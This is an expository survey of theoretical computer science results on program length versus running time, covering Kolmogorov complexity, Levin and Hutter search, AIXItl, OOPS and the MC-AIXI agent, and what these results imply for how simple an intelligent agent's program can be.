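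Liu and Pass (2020) prove in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is "mildly hard on average" to compute. This means that, for some polynomial $p$, every fast method, including randomized ones, gives the wrong value for at least a fraction $1/p(n)$ of $n$-bit strings. The theorem holds for every polynomial time limit at least slightly larger than $n$.

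The trivial guess $K^t(x) = n$ is close to correct for almost every string, so the difficulty must come from fairly rare strings or from getting the exact value. But the argument about simple solvers concerns the rare compressible strings. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) interprets the theorem as a limit on recovering the length of a string's shortest fast description from the string alone. So if one-way functions exist, someone given a long, fast solver has no generally reliable and efficient way to tell whether a much shorter one would do the same job in the same time.

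### Storing chess endgames

An endgame tablebase is a table that gives the outcome of every chess position with only a few pieces left on the board. With a good tablebase, a computer can play these positions perfectly after a few lookups. The widely used Syzygy tablebases have these approximate sizes:

| Pieces, including kings | Positions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 26 billion | 1 gigabyte |
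| Up to 6 | 3.8 trillion | 150 gigabytes |
| Up to 7 | 424 trillion | 18 terabytes |

The largest set of tables is compressed to less than half a bit per position. Its Kolmogorov complexity is far lower than even that compressed size, because a short program can generate the set. The program starts from all the checkmates, works backwards to the positions that lead to them, and repeats until nothing changes. The rules of chess, this procedure and the compression method might take 100,000 bits, about a billionth of the set's size.

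A player who kept only the short program would have to reconstruct the relevant tables before moving, or search forward from the current position. In one seven-piece position, the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate, so a simple forward search would take far too long. As a compromise, a player could store the six-piece tables and, when seven pieces are left, search for a capture that leads to a known win.

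The amount of storage also depends on what counts as a solution. The Lomonosov tablebases, which a team at Moscow State University completed in 2012, take about 140 terabytes for seven pieces because they record the number of moves to checkmate. Syzygy records the result and the distance to the next capture or pawn move, which is enough to win but doesn't always give the fastest win. Some endgames require almost no storage, such as king and rook against a lone king, which a beginner can learn to win from a page of instructions.

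Other endgames may also have short, fast rules that nobody has found. The sizes in the table are upper limits for known methods, and the success of compression is a reason not to treat them as necessary. There is no proof that a fast solver for chess endgames must be long, unlike for the million-bit string.

### Predictors that have a time limit

Legg's proof that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ needs about $n$ bits relies on sequences that are extremely slow to compute. If we exclude those sequences, the bound no longer holds, because Legg also proves that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the $k$th bit in fewer than $2^k$ steps for all sufficiently large $k$.

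After seeing $n$ bits, this predictor does the following:

1. Run every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps.
2. Keep those that print at least $n+1$ bits and match the $n$ bits seen so far.
3. Guess the next bit of the first one in a fixed order.

The predictor doesn't need $h$, the number of programs that print forever, because it stops waiting for a program once the deadline passes. As $n$ grows, the list of candidates eventually includes the program that generates the sequence, and the wrong programs ahead of it drop out. The proof is unconditional, and Legg notes that a faster-growing computable limit such as $2^{2^n}$ would work as well.

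The predictor needs about $4^{n+1}$ steps to predict bit $n+1$. For the 21st bit, that is about four trillion steps, which a computer could do in an hour or so. For the 101st bit, it is about $10^{61}$.

If the predictor must also be fast, the lower bound applies again. A program that runs the predictor and prints the opposite of each guess takes barely more time per bit than the predictor does. So if a fast predictor learns every sequence that programs of up to $n$ bits can generate in slightly more time than the predictor uses, its complexity must be at least about $n$. Legg mentions this only briefly, but the proof is the same as before and needs no assumption about one-way functions. This result also avoids the objection to the million-bit string, because the sequence that defeats a fast predictor can be generated quickly and the predictor's guesses are easy to check against it.

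The lower bound doesn't apply to Legg's short predictor because its opposite sequence takes too long to generate to belong to the set it has to learn. But the predictor doesn't need exponential time for this. Suppose that a program generates the first $k$ bits within $k^2$ steps. Another predictor could spend about $k^2$ steps checking programs in order, discarding each one that prints a wrong bit or exceeds the time limit, and then use the program it has reached to make its guess. Every wrong program eventually fails, so the predictor settles on one that prints the right sequence. Each prediction takes longer than generating the sequence by only a modest factor.

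The predictor saves computing time but makes more mistakes. If the right program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor may have to discard up to $10^{301}$ others first. At $k^2$ steps per round, it could need more than $10^{150}$ bits of data to reach the right one. This still counts as learning under Legg's definition, which requires only that the mistakes stop eventually.

Legg therefore suggests limiting the computing time of both the predictor and the program that generates the sequence, and considering how quickly the predictor learns. He admits this makes the analysis much harder. Such a standard would probably favour longer predictors, because building in useful information about which programs to try makes a predictor longer but can save time and data.

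### Logical depth

The million-bit string has a very short program, but that program takes about $10^{301{,}048}$ steps. A random string of the same length has no program much shorter than "print this", which runs quickly.

The physicist Charles Bennett (not Michael Timothy Bennett, who argued for weak hypotheses) introduced logical depth to measure this difference. As *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) recounts, the idea was to capture the computational work needed to expose a string's "buried redundancy". One simple version is

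$$\text{depth}_s(x) = \min_p \{\text{running time of } p : U(p) = x,\ \ell(p) \le K(x) + s\}$$

The significance level $s$ is the number of extra bits we allow. Bennett could have used the running time of the shortest program, but *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) explains that this would be unstable. A program only a few bits longer might be far faster, and it would then be misleading to call the string hard to compute.

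A string of a million 0s is shallow because a short program prints it quickly, and a random string is shallow because its shortest program is essentially a copy of it. The special string is deep because, provided the fixed code is small, every program that prints it takes more than $n^3 = 10^{18}$ steps, even if we allow 900,000 extra bits. The list of hash answers is probably deep too, but that depends on the unproved assumption about SHA-256.

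A related measure subtracts one complexity from the other. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) gives the definition

$$\text{depth}^t(x) = K^t(x) - K(x)$$

which is the number of extra bits a program needs because it has to finish on time. For the argument about intelligence, this is the gap between the best short solver and the best short solver that anyone could use.

Bennett also proved a "slow growth law". As *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) explains, a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process has only a small chance of doing so. A short problem description is shallow once we allow enough extra bits to store the whole description. So if every good fast agent for the problem is deep even with that many extra bits allowed, no quick procedure can reliably turn the description into such an agent.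 Doing so reliably requires either a long computation or objects that already contain the results of one, such as a finished tablebase.

The law doesn't prove that good agents are deep. A short, fast program for intelligence would have little depth, even if people needed a long time to discover it.

### Languages in which every program finishes

An engineer could guarantee that an agent always answers by writing it in a restricted programming language in which every program halts. Such languages can express most everyday computations. But in 1967, Manuel Blum proved in *On the Size of Machines* that this restriction can make programs longer by any computable factor.

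A simplified version of the proof again uses a googolplex as an enormous number with a short description. Consider all programs in the restricted language that are shorter than a googolplex bits, and define a function $f$ as follows:

1. If $i$ is no larger than the number of these programs, run the $i$th one on the input $i$ and add 1 to its answer.
2. For any larger $i$, return 0.

In an ordinary language, the program for $f$ is short, because it contains only an interpreter for the restricted language, a description of a googolplex and a little more code. It always halts, because every program it runs halts. But $f$ differs from each of the listed programs on at least one input, so no program in the restricted language shorter than a googolplex bits can compute it. A longer one can, because $f$ is a finite table followed by zeros, and the language only has to be able to store that table.

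Blum's theorem also applies to languages that give every program a fixed, computable time limit, as long as programs can look up stored answers within that limit. The long program for $f$ looks up the answer, so it is faster than the short one, which has to compute it. The theorem is unconditional, but $f$, like the million-bit string, was constructed to defeat a list of programs. It therefore shows how large the difference can be, but not how large it is for ordinary tasks.

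In 1971, Helm and Young proved a related result. For some functions, a program can be replaced by a much more efficient one only if the new program is also much larger. So a small program can't always be made fast while staying about the same length.

### What a bounded observer can learn

All these results concern the program for one string or function. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer with limited computing time who has to model a source of data. The aim is to separate the patterns the observer can learn from the part that looks random to it.

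Their method imagines sending the data in two parts, first a program that models the source, and then the data encoded with the help of that program. The program must run within a time limit $T$, both when it generates examples and when it calculates how probable a given example is. Let $P^*$ be the program that minimises the average total length:

$$P^* = \arg\min_P \bigl\{\ell(P) + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\bigr\}$$

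Here $X$ is the data and $P(X)$ is the model's probability for it. The length of $P^*$ is the *epiplexity* of the source, and the average length of the encoded data is its *time-bounded entropy*.

For example, suppose a simple model takes 1,000 bits and leaves 50,000 bits of data to send, while a detailed one takes 5,000 bits and leaves 40,000. The detailed model has the smaller total, 45,000 bits against 51,000. The epiplexity is 5,000 bits if the detailed model runs within the time limit, but 1,000 bits if it is too slow and the simple model is the best one left.

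More time can also make the best model shorter. Finzi and colleagues discuss Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules determine how a grid of cells changes from one step to the next. The rules produce recognisable objects that move and collide. An observer with unlimited time could predict the grid with a very short program that applies the rules. An observer with less time may do better with a longer program that describes the objects and how they behave. Extra time never increases the best total length, but the program's share of that total can rise or fall.

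The Game of Life therefore suggests how a simple environment could require a complex agent. The rules completely describe the environment, but an agent that doesn't have time to apply them step by step has to store shortcuts. Finzi and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level by playing against itself. The rules of the games and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, yet the trained model is large. Kolmogorov complexity seems to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, which Finzi and colleagues consider clearly wrong.

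Pseudorandom numbers show how this measure differs from $K^t$. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret string, the seed, into a long string that no fast method can distinguish from coin tosses. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits, the output's $K^t$ is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator, provided $t$ is long enough to run it. The generator and seed together form a short, fast program that predicts the output, but no fast learner without the seed can find that program from the data. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for such a learner, the source's time-bounded entropy is almost a million bits and its epiplexity is close to a small constant.

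The theorem applies to any secure pseudorandom generator, and such generators exist only if one-way functions do. Finzi and colleagues also need one-way functions to prove that epiplexity can grow without limit. Even with that assumption, their proof guarantees growth only in proportion to $\log n$. The base-2 logarithm of a trillion is about 40, so the proof falls far short of showing that a fast model of a trillion bits of data needs millions of bits. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the guaranteed growth is very modest compared with what they see in some natural data.

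For natural data, epiplexity is estimated by training neural networks. One method measures how far a network's prediction error is above its final level at each point in training, and adds up the differences. By this measure, a network that keeps improving for a long time has absorbed a lot of structure. But no one can search through all fast programs, so the method covers only the models that training produces. Neither the estimates nor the theorems rule out that a much shorter program might predict the same data equally well within the same time limit.

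## Universal search: programs that are both short and asymptotically fast

A short program can search for a fast method while it runs instead of containing one from the start. This is the strongest reply to the objection from computing time. Leonid Levin published the first version of this idea in 1973. His search procedure fits in a few lines and, for a large class of problems, is as fast as the best possible program apart from a constant factor.

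### Running every program at once

Suppose two algorithms might solve a problem and nobody knows which is faster. Running both side by side at half speed takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Hutter's guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* presents universal search, or Levin search, as an extension of this trick to all programs. There are infinitely many programs, so they can't get equal shares of the time. Each program $p$ gets the fraction $2^{-\ell(p)}$, the same as its weight in Solomonoff's prior, so the fractions add up to at most 1.

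Most of these programs print nonsense, so the search has to check every output. It therefore suits problems where, given a fast function $g$ and a value $x$, the task is to find some $y$ with $g(y) = x$. In factoring, for example, $g$ multiplies two numbers and $x$ is the product.

Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version for an ordinary computer, which runs one program at a time:

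1. Set the budget $T$ to 2 steps.
2. Run every program of up to $\log_2 T$ bits for $T \times 2^{-\ell(p)}$ steps, and check what it prints.
3. If an output is correct, print it and halt. Otherwise, double $T$ and go back to step 2.

With a budget of 1,024 steps, a 3-bit program runs for 128 steps and a 10-bit program for one. A solver $p$ finishes as soon as its share of the budget covers its running time plus the time to check its answer. With perfect time-sharing, this gives

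$$\text{time of the search} \le 2^{\ell(p)} \times (\text{time of } p + \text{time to check})$$

The repeated rounds add at most a factor of four. The bound holds for every program $p$ that solves the problem, including those nobody has discovered. The blog post *Universal Search* (2003) therefore gives a factoring algorithm within a constant factor of the best possible one.

Levin search also shows why the argument from simple problems to simple solvers would hold under a polynomial time limit if P = NP. Some program $p$ would find every quickly checkable answer in polynomial time. Levin search would do so too, even if nobody knew which program $p$ was, because its slowdown factor of $2^{\ell(p)}$ doesn't grow with the input.

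### The price of each bit

The factor $2^{\ell(p)}$ is constant but rarely small. Suppose that the solver alone needs 1,000 steps, including the check, on a computer that performs a billion steps a second:

| Length of the solver | Factor | Time for Levin search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | $10^6$ | 1 second |
| 50 bits | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 36 years |
| 100 bits | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $4 \times 10^{16}$ years |
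| 1,000 bits | $1.1 \times 10^{301}$ | $3 \times 10^{287}$ years |

A hundred bits is about 13 characters of text, and the search for a solver of that length would take about three million times the age of the universe. Even a computer made of every atom in the observable universe and running since the Big Bang could not have searched much beyond solvers of 400 bits.

Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, describes the search through a measure that adds the two costs together:

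$$Kt(w \mid x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) + \log_2 T : U(p,x) = w \text{ in } T \text{ steps, including the check}\}$$

This $Kt$ differs from $K^t$, which sets a fixed time limit and counts only program length. A 20-bit program that runs for $2^{30}$ steps and a 40-bit program that runs for $2^{10}$ steps both give a $Kt$ of 50, and Levin search needs about $2^{50}$ steps to reach either. The search goes through possible answers in order of $Kt$, so it may find a long proof before a short one if the short one is harder to produce. One more bit of program length offsets a halving of the running time, just as each stored bit halved the search for hash answers.

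The choice of reference machine matters much more in Levin search than for Kolmogorov complexity, because each extra bit of program length can double the running time. A 200-bit interpreter adds at most 200 bits to any Kolmogorov complexity, which is often negligible. In Levin search, the same 200 bits can multiply the running time by about $10^{60}$.

Levin nevertheless doubts that the constants have to be enormous. Human brains evolved for "jumping in trees", he writes, yet people prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so he argues that they must have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. He suspects that the brain works with a language that wastes very few bits, citing as evidence that people largely agree about what is neat and what is cumbersome. He admits that this is only a feeling, and turns it into an open question about problems to which all other search problems reduce, such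 as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no linked points match. He asks whether every algorithm for such a problem can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of inputs.

Fermat's theorem seems weak evidence for a small constant. Andrew Wiles's proof used several centuries of published mathematics, and a language that can state the proof's next step briefly must already contain much of that mathematics. The bits saved in the solver would reappear in the language's interpreter, as they did with the rigged reference machines.

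Verifying policies is a further difficulty for agents. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) points out that Levin search assumes a fast way to verify a policy, and that when the task or the policy involves chance, verification no longer takes a constant amount of effort. Distinguishing a policy that wins 51% of its games from one that wins 50% takes about 10,000 games.

### Searching through proofs

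Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removes both the need to check answers and the large multiplicative factor. His method starts from a program $p^*$ that computes the right answers, perhaps very slowly, and looks for a faster program with a proof that it computes the same function. It runs three processes side by side:

- Process A, with 10% of the time, goes through all possible proofs in a fixed formal system. When a proof shows that some program $p$ always gives the same answers as $p^*$ and takes at most $t_p(x)$ steps on any input $x$, A adds $p$ and its time bound to a list.
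- Process B, also with 10%, calculates the listed time bounds for the current input, giving more time to shorter entries. It keeps track of the program with the lowest bound so far.
- Process C, with 80%, runs the program with the lowest bound for 1 step, then from the beginning for 2 steps, then 4, and so on. At the start of each round it switches to a better program if B has found one. It begins with $p^*$ itself, and when a program finishes, C prints the answer and stops all three processes.

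Let $M$ be the whole procedure. Hutter proves that for every program $p$ with such a proof,

$$\text{time}_M(x) \le 5\,t_p(x) + d_p\,\text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate the bound $t_p(x)$, and

$$d_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\ell(p)+\ell(t_p)} \qquad c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\ell(\text{proof})+1} \cdot O(\ell(\text{proof})^2)$$

The factor of 5 comes from process C. Doubling the number of steps in each round wastes at most a factor of four, and C gets 80% of the time, so the total is 4/0.8 = 5. Hutter could reduce this to just above 4 by giving C a larger share, but that would make the other two constants larger. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) reports a later reduction to just above 1.

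The constant $c_p$ is the time process A takes. There are fewer than $2^{\ell+1}$ proofs of up to $\ell$ bits, and checking one takes about $\ell^2$ steps. The constant $d_p$ is about as large as Levin's factor, but it multiplies only the time needed to calculate the bound, and that time is often tiny.

Hutter's example is the multiplication of two $n \times n$ matrices. The standard method takes $n^2(2n-1)$ steps, and Volker Strassen found one that takes about $c \cdot n^{2.81}$ for some constant $c$. Nobody knows whether any method takes only $d \cdot n^2 \log n$ steps for some constant $d$. If one exists and its correctness and speed can be proved, $M$ will multiply matrices in at most $5d \cdot n^2 \log n$ steps plus terms that grow much more slowly, even if the author of $M$ did not know the method. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $d = 1$, the leading term is about 6.6 billion steps, compared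 with two trillion for the standard method.

### What a 1,000-bit proof costs

For that comparison to matter, process A first has to find the proof. Suppose that the proof is 1,000 bits long, or 125 characters, which is very short for a formal proof about a program. If checking it takes exactly $\ell^2$ steps, the formula gives

$$c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{1001} \cdot 1000^2 \approx 10^{309}$$

The imaginary computer made of all the atoms in the universe would have completed fewer than $10^{120}$ steps. The guaranteed saving would outweigh this constant only for matrices with about $10^{103}$ rows or more, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. On any input a real computer could store, process A would find nothing useful in time, and $M$ would in effect run the standard method, up to five times more slowly.

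A programmer who already had the proof could put the fast program directly into the code. That would add fewer than 1,000 bits, since the last line of the proof has to contain $p$, and it would save up to $10^{309}$ steps. Storing only the first 960 bits of the proof would leave about $2^{40}$ candidates to check. So $M$ is short because it leaves out the fast program and searches for the missing bits instead. The longer the fast program is, the longer this search takes. If the best solver is a megabyte long, its proof is longer still, and $c_p$ has more than two million digits.

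$M$ needs to search only once if it remembers where it stopped, because process A does not depend on the input. Hutter also hopes that better theorem-provers could reduce the constants, and mentions a special form of proof that a computer can check exponentially faster. That form would help less than he suggests, because checking accounts only for the factor $\ell^2$, and there would still be about $2^\ell$ candidate proofs.

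Chedid claims a variant with no large constant. His analysis assumes that the search ends within $t_p(x)$ steps, but his procedure can't write down a proof of $\ell$ bits until its budget exceeds $2^\ell$. The assumption therefore holds only for inputs on which the fast program takes at least that long.

### Where the guarantee applies

Hutter's bound compares running times as inputs grow without limit, but many problems have a fixed size. In Connect Four, looking up a move in the 13.5-trillion-bit table of perfect moves takes very little time. $M$ matches the table "up to a constant", but that constant is larger than 2 to the power of 13.5 trillion. Hutter's bound is also consistent with the proof that no short program prints the special million-bit string quickly, because $M$ can satisfy the bound despite a fixed delay of any length.

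The problem also needs an exact specification, and Hutter says his theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his 2007 account of AIXI, gives the example of finding a painting that a particular person will like. Nobody can write down the scoring rule without scanning that person's brain, so a proof would have no rule to refer to.

Finally, $M$ considers only programs with proofs. *Universal Search* notes that a good heuristic for factoring might have no proof of correctness or of its running time. Levin search would still use it, since it checks the factors, but Hutter's method would ignore it. If a program is provably correct and the only known way to calculate its running time is to run it, $t_p(x)$ and $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ are about the same. The bound then becomes roughly $(5 + d_p)$ times the running time, which is again a large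 multiplicative factor.

### The fastest program and the shortest

Within these limits, Hutter draws a conclusion that bears directly on whether good solvers are simple. Compressing a program often makes it slower, so one might expect the shortest program for a function to be among the slowest. Let $K''(p^*)$ be the length of the shortest program that provably computes the same function as $p^*$. Hutter proves that some program $\tilde p$ computes this function and satisfies two conditions at once:

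1. Its length is at most $K''(p^*) + O(1)$.
2. Its running time satisfies the bound for $M$, with slightly different constants.

The proof's only step is to give $M$ the shortest program that provably computes the function, in place of $p^*$. The three processes add a fixed amount of code, and the speed of the starting program hardly matters because they replace it.

Hutter summarises the result by saying that the fastest program for a function is also among the shortest that provably compute it. "Fastest" here allows a factor of 5 and the two constants, and "shortest" allows a fixed number of extra bits. In his words, looking for larger programs "saves at most a finite number of computation steps". In the example above, that number could be as large as $10^{309}$.

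The computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas pointed out that $\tilde p$ does not *provably* compute the function. If the formal system were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, and process A would accept wrong programs. A proof inside the system that $\tilde p$ is always right would therefore prove the system consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So $\tilde p$ is about as short as the shortest program that provably computes the function, but it is not itself such a program.

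### Functions that have no fastest program

Manuel Blum published his speed-up theorem in 1967, the same year as his theorem on program size, and it seems to rule out any result like Hutter's. It states that for any chosen speed-up, such as from $2^s$ steps to $s$, there is a function such that for every program that computes it, another program that computes it achieves at least this speed-up on all but finitely many inputs.

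A list of such programs might begin with one that takes $2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$ steps, a tower of $n$ twos. The next takes a tower of $n-1$ twos, the one after that $n-2$, and so on forever. Each is exponentially faster than the one before. The faster programs are also longer, and no program can generate the list.

Hutter's $M$ also computes such a function, so some program $q$ must be exponentially faster than $M$ on nearly all inputs. If $q$ had a proof of correctness in the formal system, counting its steps would give a time bound, and by Hutter's theorem $M$ could be slower than $q$ by at most a constant factor and an additive constant. An exponential gap eventually exceeds both, so $q$ has no such proof, even though it is correct.

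Hutter avoids Blum's theorem by leaving programs like $q$ out of the comparison, and he acknowledges that this restriction is essential. The restriction also explains how his result is compatible with Helm and Young's functions, for which much faster programs have to be much larger. He considers provability a weak requirement in practice, because people who invent an algorithm for a well-specified problem usually prove that it works. That seems right for sorting or matrix multiplication, but it is much less clear for an agent that has to do well in an unknown environment.

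### AIXItl

Hutter designed AIXItl, a search for agents, before his search for fast algorithms. AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI that limits programs to length $l$ and time $t$ per cycle. It runs every program within those limits on the history so far and follows the one with the best prospects.

The difficulty is to determine which one that is, because a program can approach AIXI's expected reward for a policy only from below. Hutter therefore requires each candidate to output two things in every cycle, an action and a rating, which is the future reward it expects. To prevent inflated ratings, he accepts only candidates with a proof that the rating never exceeds the true expected reward. AIXItl then works as follows:

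1. Go through every string of $l_P$ bits and keep those that prove of some program that it never overrates itself.
2. Discard programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs for up to $t$ steps. A program that doesn't finish in time gets a rating of zero.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest rating, receive the environment's response, and repeat step 3.

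Hutter proves that in every cycle AIXItl's rating is at least as high as any program's within the limits that has a proof of up to $l_P$ bits. AIXItl is short because its length grows only with $\log(l \cdot t \cdot l_P)$. For $l = 1{,}000$, $t$ = one million and $l_P = 10{,}000$, specifying the limits takes about 43 bits, and the remaining code is the same for all limits.

The theorem is about ratings, which may differ from the rewards an agent would earn. Suppose one program can prove an expected reward of 0.4 and would earn 0.45, while another can prove only 0.1 but would earn 0.9. AIXItl follows the first because its proven rating is higher. Hutter lists this as a limitation, though he doubts that sophisticated policies could choose good actions without some way of justifying them. He also notes that AIXItl may switch programs mid-plan, and that taking over another player's chess game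 is usually hard.

The setup takes about $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, and each cycle takes about $t \cdot 2^l$. With the limits above, choosing one action takes roughly $10^{307}$ steps. In terms of Salamon's function $k(x,y)$, AIXItl gives a short program for a high $x$ only when $y$ is this large.

Hutter (2000) wrote in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* that removing the factor $2^l$ without giving up universality "will probably be a very difficult task". The 2007 account changes "probably" to "almost certainly". A footnote in that account describes the search through proofs as an elegant *theoretical* solution, but that method replaces the factor with an even larger additive constant.

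Hutter also considers the possibility that short programs are not enough in practice. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* disagrees "from a theoretical point of view" with researchers who think intelligence can't be condensed into a few formulas, but accepts that a practical system should probably have many special-purpose methods from the start. Hutter calls another problem more serious. Evolution had enormous computing power, and may have stored in human genes the results of computations that no clever short algorithm could repeat in a reasonable time. If so, he writes, nobody could derive an efficient algorithm from a simple formal definition of AI.

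### Reusing earlier solutions

Levin's and Hutter's methods start every new problem from scratch. Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to reduce the constants by letting a search reuse what it found on earlier problems. His *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider $2^{500}$ finite" and describes OOPS, a system that solves a series of tasks and stores each solution. OOPS spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful program and half on fresh ones. New programs can call or copy the stored solutions, and they can make particular instructions more likely in the rest of their own code.

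Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks has $2^n - 1$ moves, more than a billion for 30 disks, but a few lines of recursive code produce it for any $n$. In a week on a personal computer, OOPS could not get beyond three disks. Schmidhuber then trained it on an easier task, printing $n$ 1s followed by $n$ 2s, which it mastered in about seven hours. After about three more days, it found a ten-instruction program that solved the Hanoi puzzle for every case up to 30 disks.

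The solver's first three instructions raise the probability of the instructions in the stored solution to the easier task, so the search had about one chance in $10^{10}$ of generating the complete solver, equivalent to a program of 33 bits. Without the stored solution, the essential part alone would have been equivalent to 44 bits. Schmidhuber estimates the saving at a factor of about 1,000, consistent with a factor of two for each bit.

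His Gödel machine can also replace the search procedure. According to *Gödel Machines*, it rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the change is useful, which can reduce the constants hidden by $O(\cdot)$ notation if the gain is provable. But it has to find the first useful proof with its original search procedure, which could still take far too long if the proof is long.

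Schmidhuber provided much of the help in the Hanoi experiment. He supplied instructions for moving a disk and swapping pegs, and made some of the relevant instructions more likely before the search began. He calculates that a language containing only the seven instructions in the essential part of the solver would have reduced that part to the equivalent of 20 bits. The search could then have solved the ten-disk puzzle in less than an hour, with no training on easier tasks.

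## A simple learning rule and the complex agent it produces

Training on the easier task changed the program Schmidhuber had started. OOPS now held a stored solution that cut the computation needed for the next search by a factor of about a thousand. Most learning systems change like this, so "the solution" to the problem of intelligence can mean either of two programs: the learning rule, which turns experience into behaviour, or the trained agent, which includes what the rule has retained from that experience.

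The AIXI equation defines a learning rule. Hutter describes AIXI as "born" with essentially no knowledge of our world, and writes that a robot with an AIXI brain would at first need a teacher to keep it from running out of battery. So even if the equation's brevity were a reason to expect a short learning rule, it would not follow that the agent has a short program once it has learned enough to be competent.

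### How much complexity training can add

Suppose a learning rule $A$ reads training data $d$ and a random seed $s$ (a number from which a program generates its random choices) and prints a trained agent $\pi$. Anyone can reproduce $\pi$ by taking the shortest programs for $A$, $d$ and $s$ and adding a few lines that run $A$ on the other two. Therefore

$$K(\pi) \le K(A) + K(d) + K(s) + O(1)$$

If $A$ is short, nearly all of a complex agent's information has to come from the data or the seed.

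The agent may store much less than the bound allows. In the two-coin guessing game, a player who counts heads needs a learning rule of only a few lines. After 1,000 rounds, a full record of the tosses could take 2,000 bits, but the count takes only 11. Random bits from the seed can also make an agent more complex without improving it, as the random digits did to the Connect Four program.

If the agent gathers its data by acting in an environment $\mu$, a program can regenerate the data by running the two against each other. After $t$ cycles,

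$$K(\pi_t) \le K(A) + K(\mu) + K(t) + K(s) + O(1)$$

So a short learning rule in a simple environment produces an agent with a short description, however large its memory grows. For example, the rules of the game, the learning code and a seed are enough to repeat AlphaZero's training and reproduce the network. A chatbot, by contrast, is trained on text that people wrote, and no known short program would regenerate that text.

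### A version of AIXI that runs

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes a scaled-down AIXI, usually called MC-AIXI, which replaces the two parts of the AIXI equation that no computer can carry out.

MC-AIXI replaces AIXI's hypotheses, which are all possible programs, with prediction suffix trees. A tree predicts the next bit of the history from the bits just before it, by counting how often a 0 or a 1 followed those same bits in the past. It can use more of the preceding bits in some situations than in others. Each tree has weight $2^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ is the number of bits needed to write down its shape, so simpler trees get more weight, as simpler programs do in AIXI.

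Even trees that look back at most five bits come in 458,330 shapes, and in the experiments MC-AIXI looked back up to 96 bits or slightly more. It can still compute the whole weighted mixture exactly, because different trees share branches. Working up from the bottom, it gives each node $n$ the value

$$P_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{P}_n + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

Here $\hat{P}_n$ is the probability of the bits seen at the node, computed from that node's own counts, and $P_{n0}$ and $P_{n1}$ are the values of the two nodes below it. The first term covers the trees that stop at this node, and the second covers those that branch on one more bit of history. Each new bit changes only the nodes along one path, so an update takes time proportional to the tree's depth.

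AIXI also plans by considering every possible future. MC-AIXI instead samples hundreds or thousands of futures from its mixture, samples more often for actions that have looked good so far, and looks between two and twelve cycles ahead.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine games without giving it the rules. On eight of them it came close to the best possible score. These are the resources it needed for four of the eight:

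| Game | Cycles of experience | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells in a row | 5,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| Choosing between two doors, one of which hides a tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses against a random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with a three-card deck | 5 million | 0.1 seconds |

The ninth game was a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The game has about $10^{60}$ states, and nobody knows the best possible score. MC-AIXI learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. MC-AIXI matched or beat two other learning programs in every comparison Veness and colleagues could make.

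The Pacman agent also illustrates the bound. After 50,000 cycles its trees could have had roughly 100 million nodes, but the history determines every count in them. Each cycle adds 26 bits to the history (2 for the action, 16 for the observation and 8 for the reward), so the trees add at most 1.3 million bits, or about 160 kilobytes, to the complexity of the code.

In the 2010 LessWrong discussion of Salamon's question, Veness, a developer of MC-AIXI, warned that this three-megabyte approximation of AIXI could exploit only very simple structure. Without such structure, he added, it does little better than learning by rote. One person who had tried it thought that a hundred years of improvements in computer speed would not enable it to tell two faces apart in photographs. Veness agreed about the photographs, but replied that more computing power would help significantly.

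According to the paper, this is because the agent needs a prohibitive amount of experience if only a large suffix tree can predict its environment. Veness and colleagues add that working out when to explore takes too much computation, so MC-AIXI relies on random actions that become rarer over time. The experiment therefore shows that a short learning rule with AIXI's structure can work in small worlds, but it is weak evidence about larger ones, where the choice of hypotheses matters more.

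Later work has mostly changed those hypotheses. In 2022, Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Kee Siong Ng let the trees branch on logical statements about the history as well as on recent bits, and used the resulting agent to control simulated epidemics. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs to see how closely the networks could match Solomonoff's predictions.

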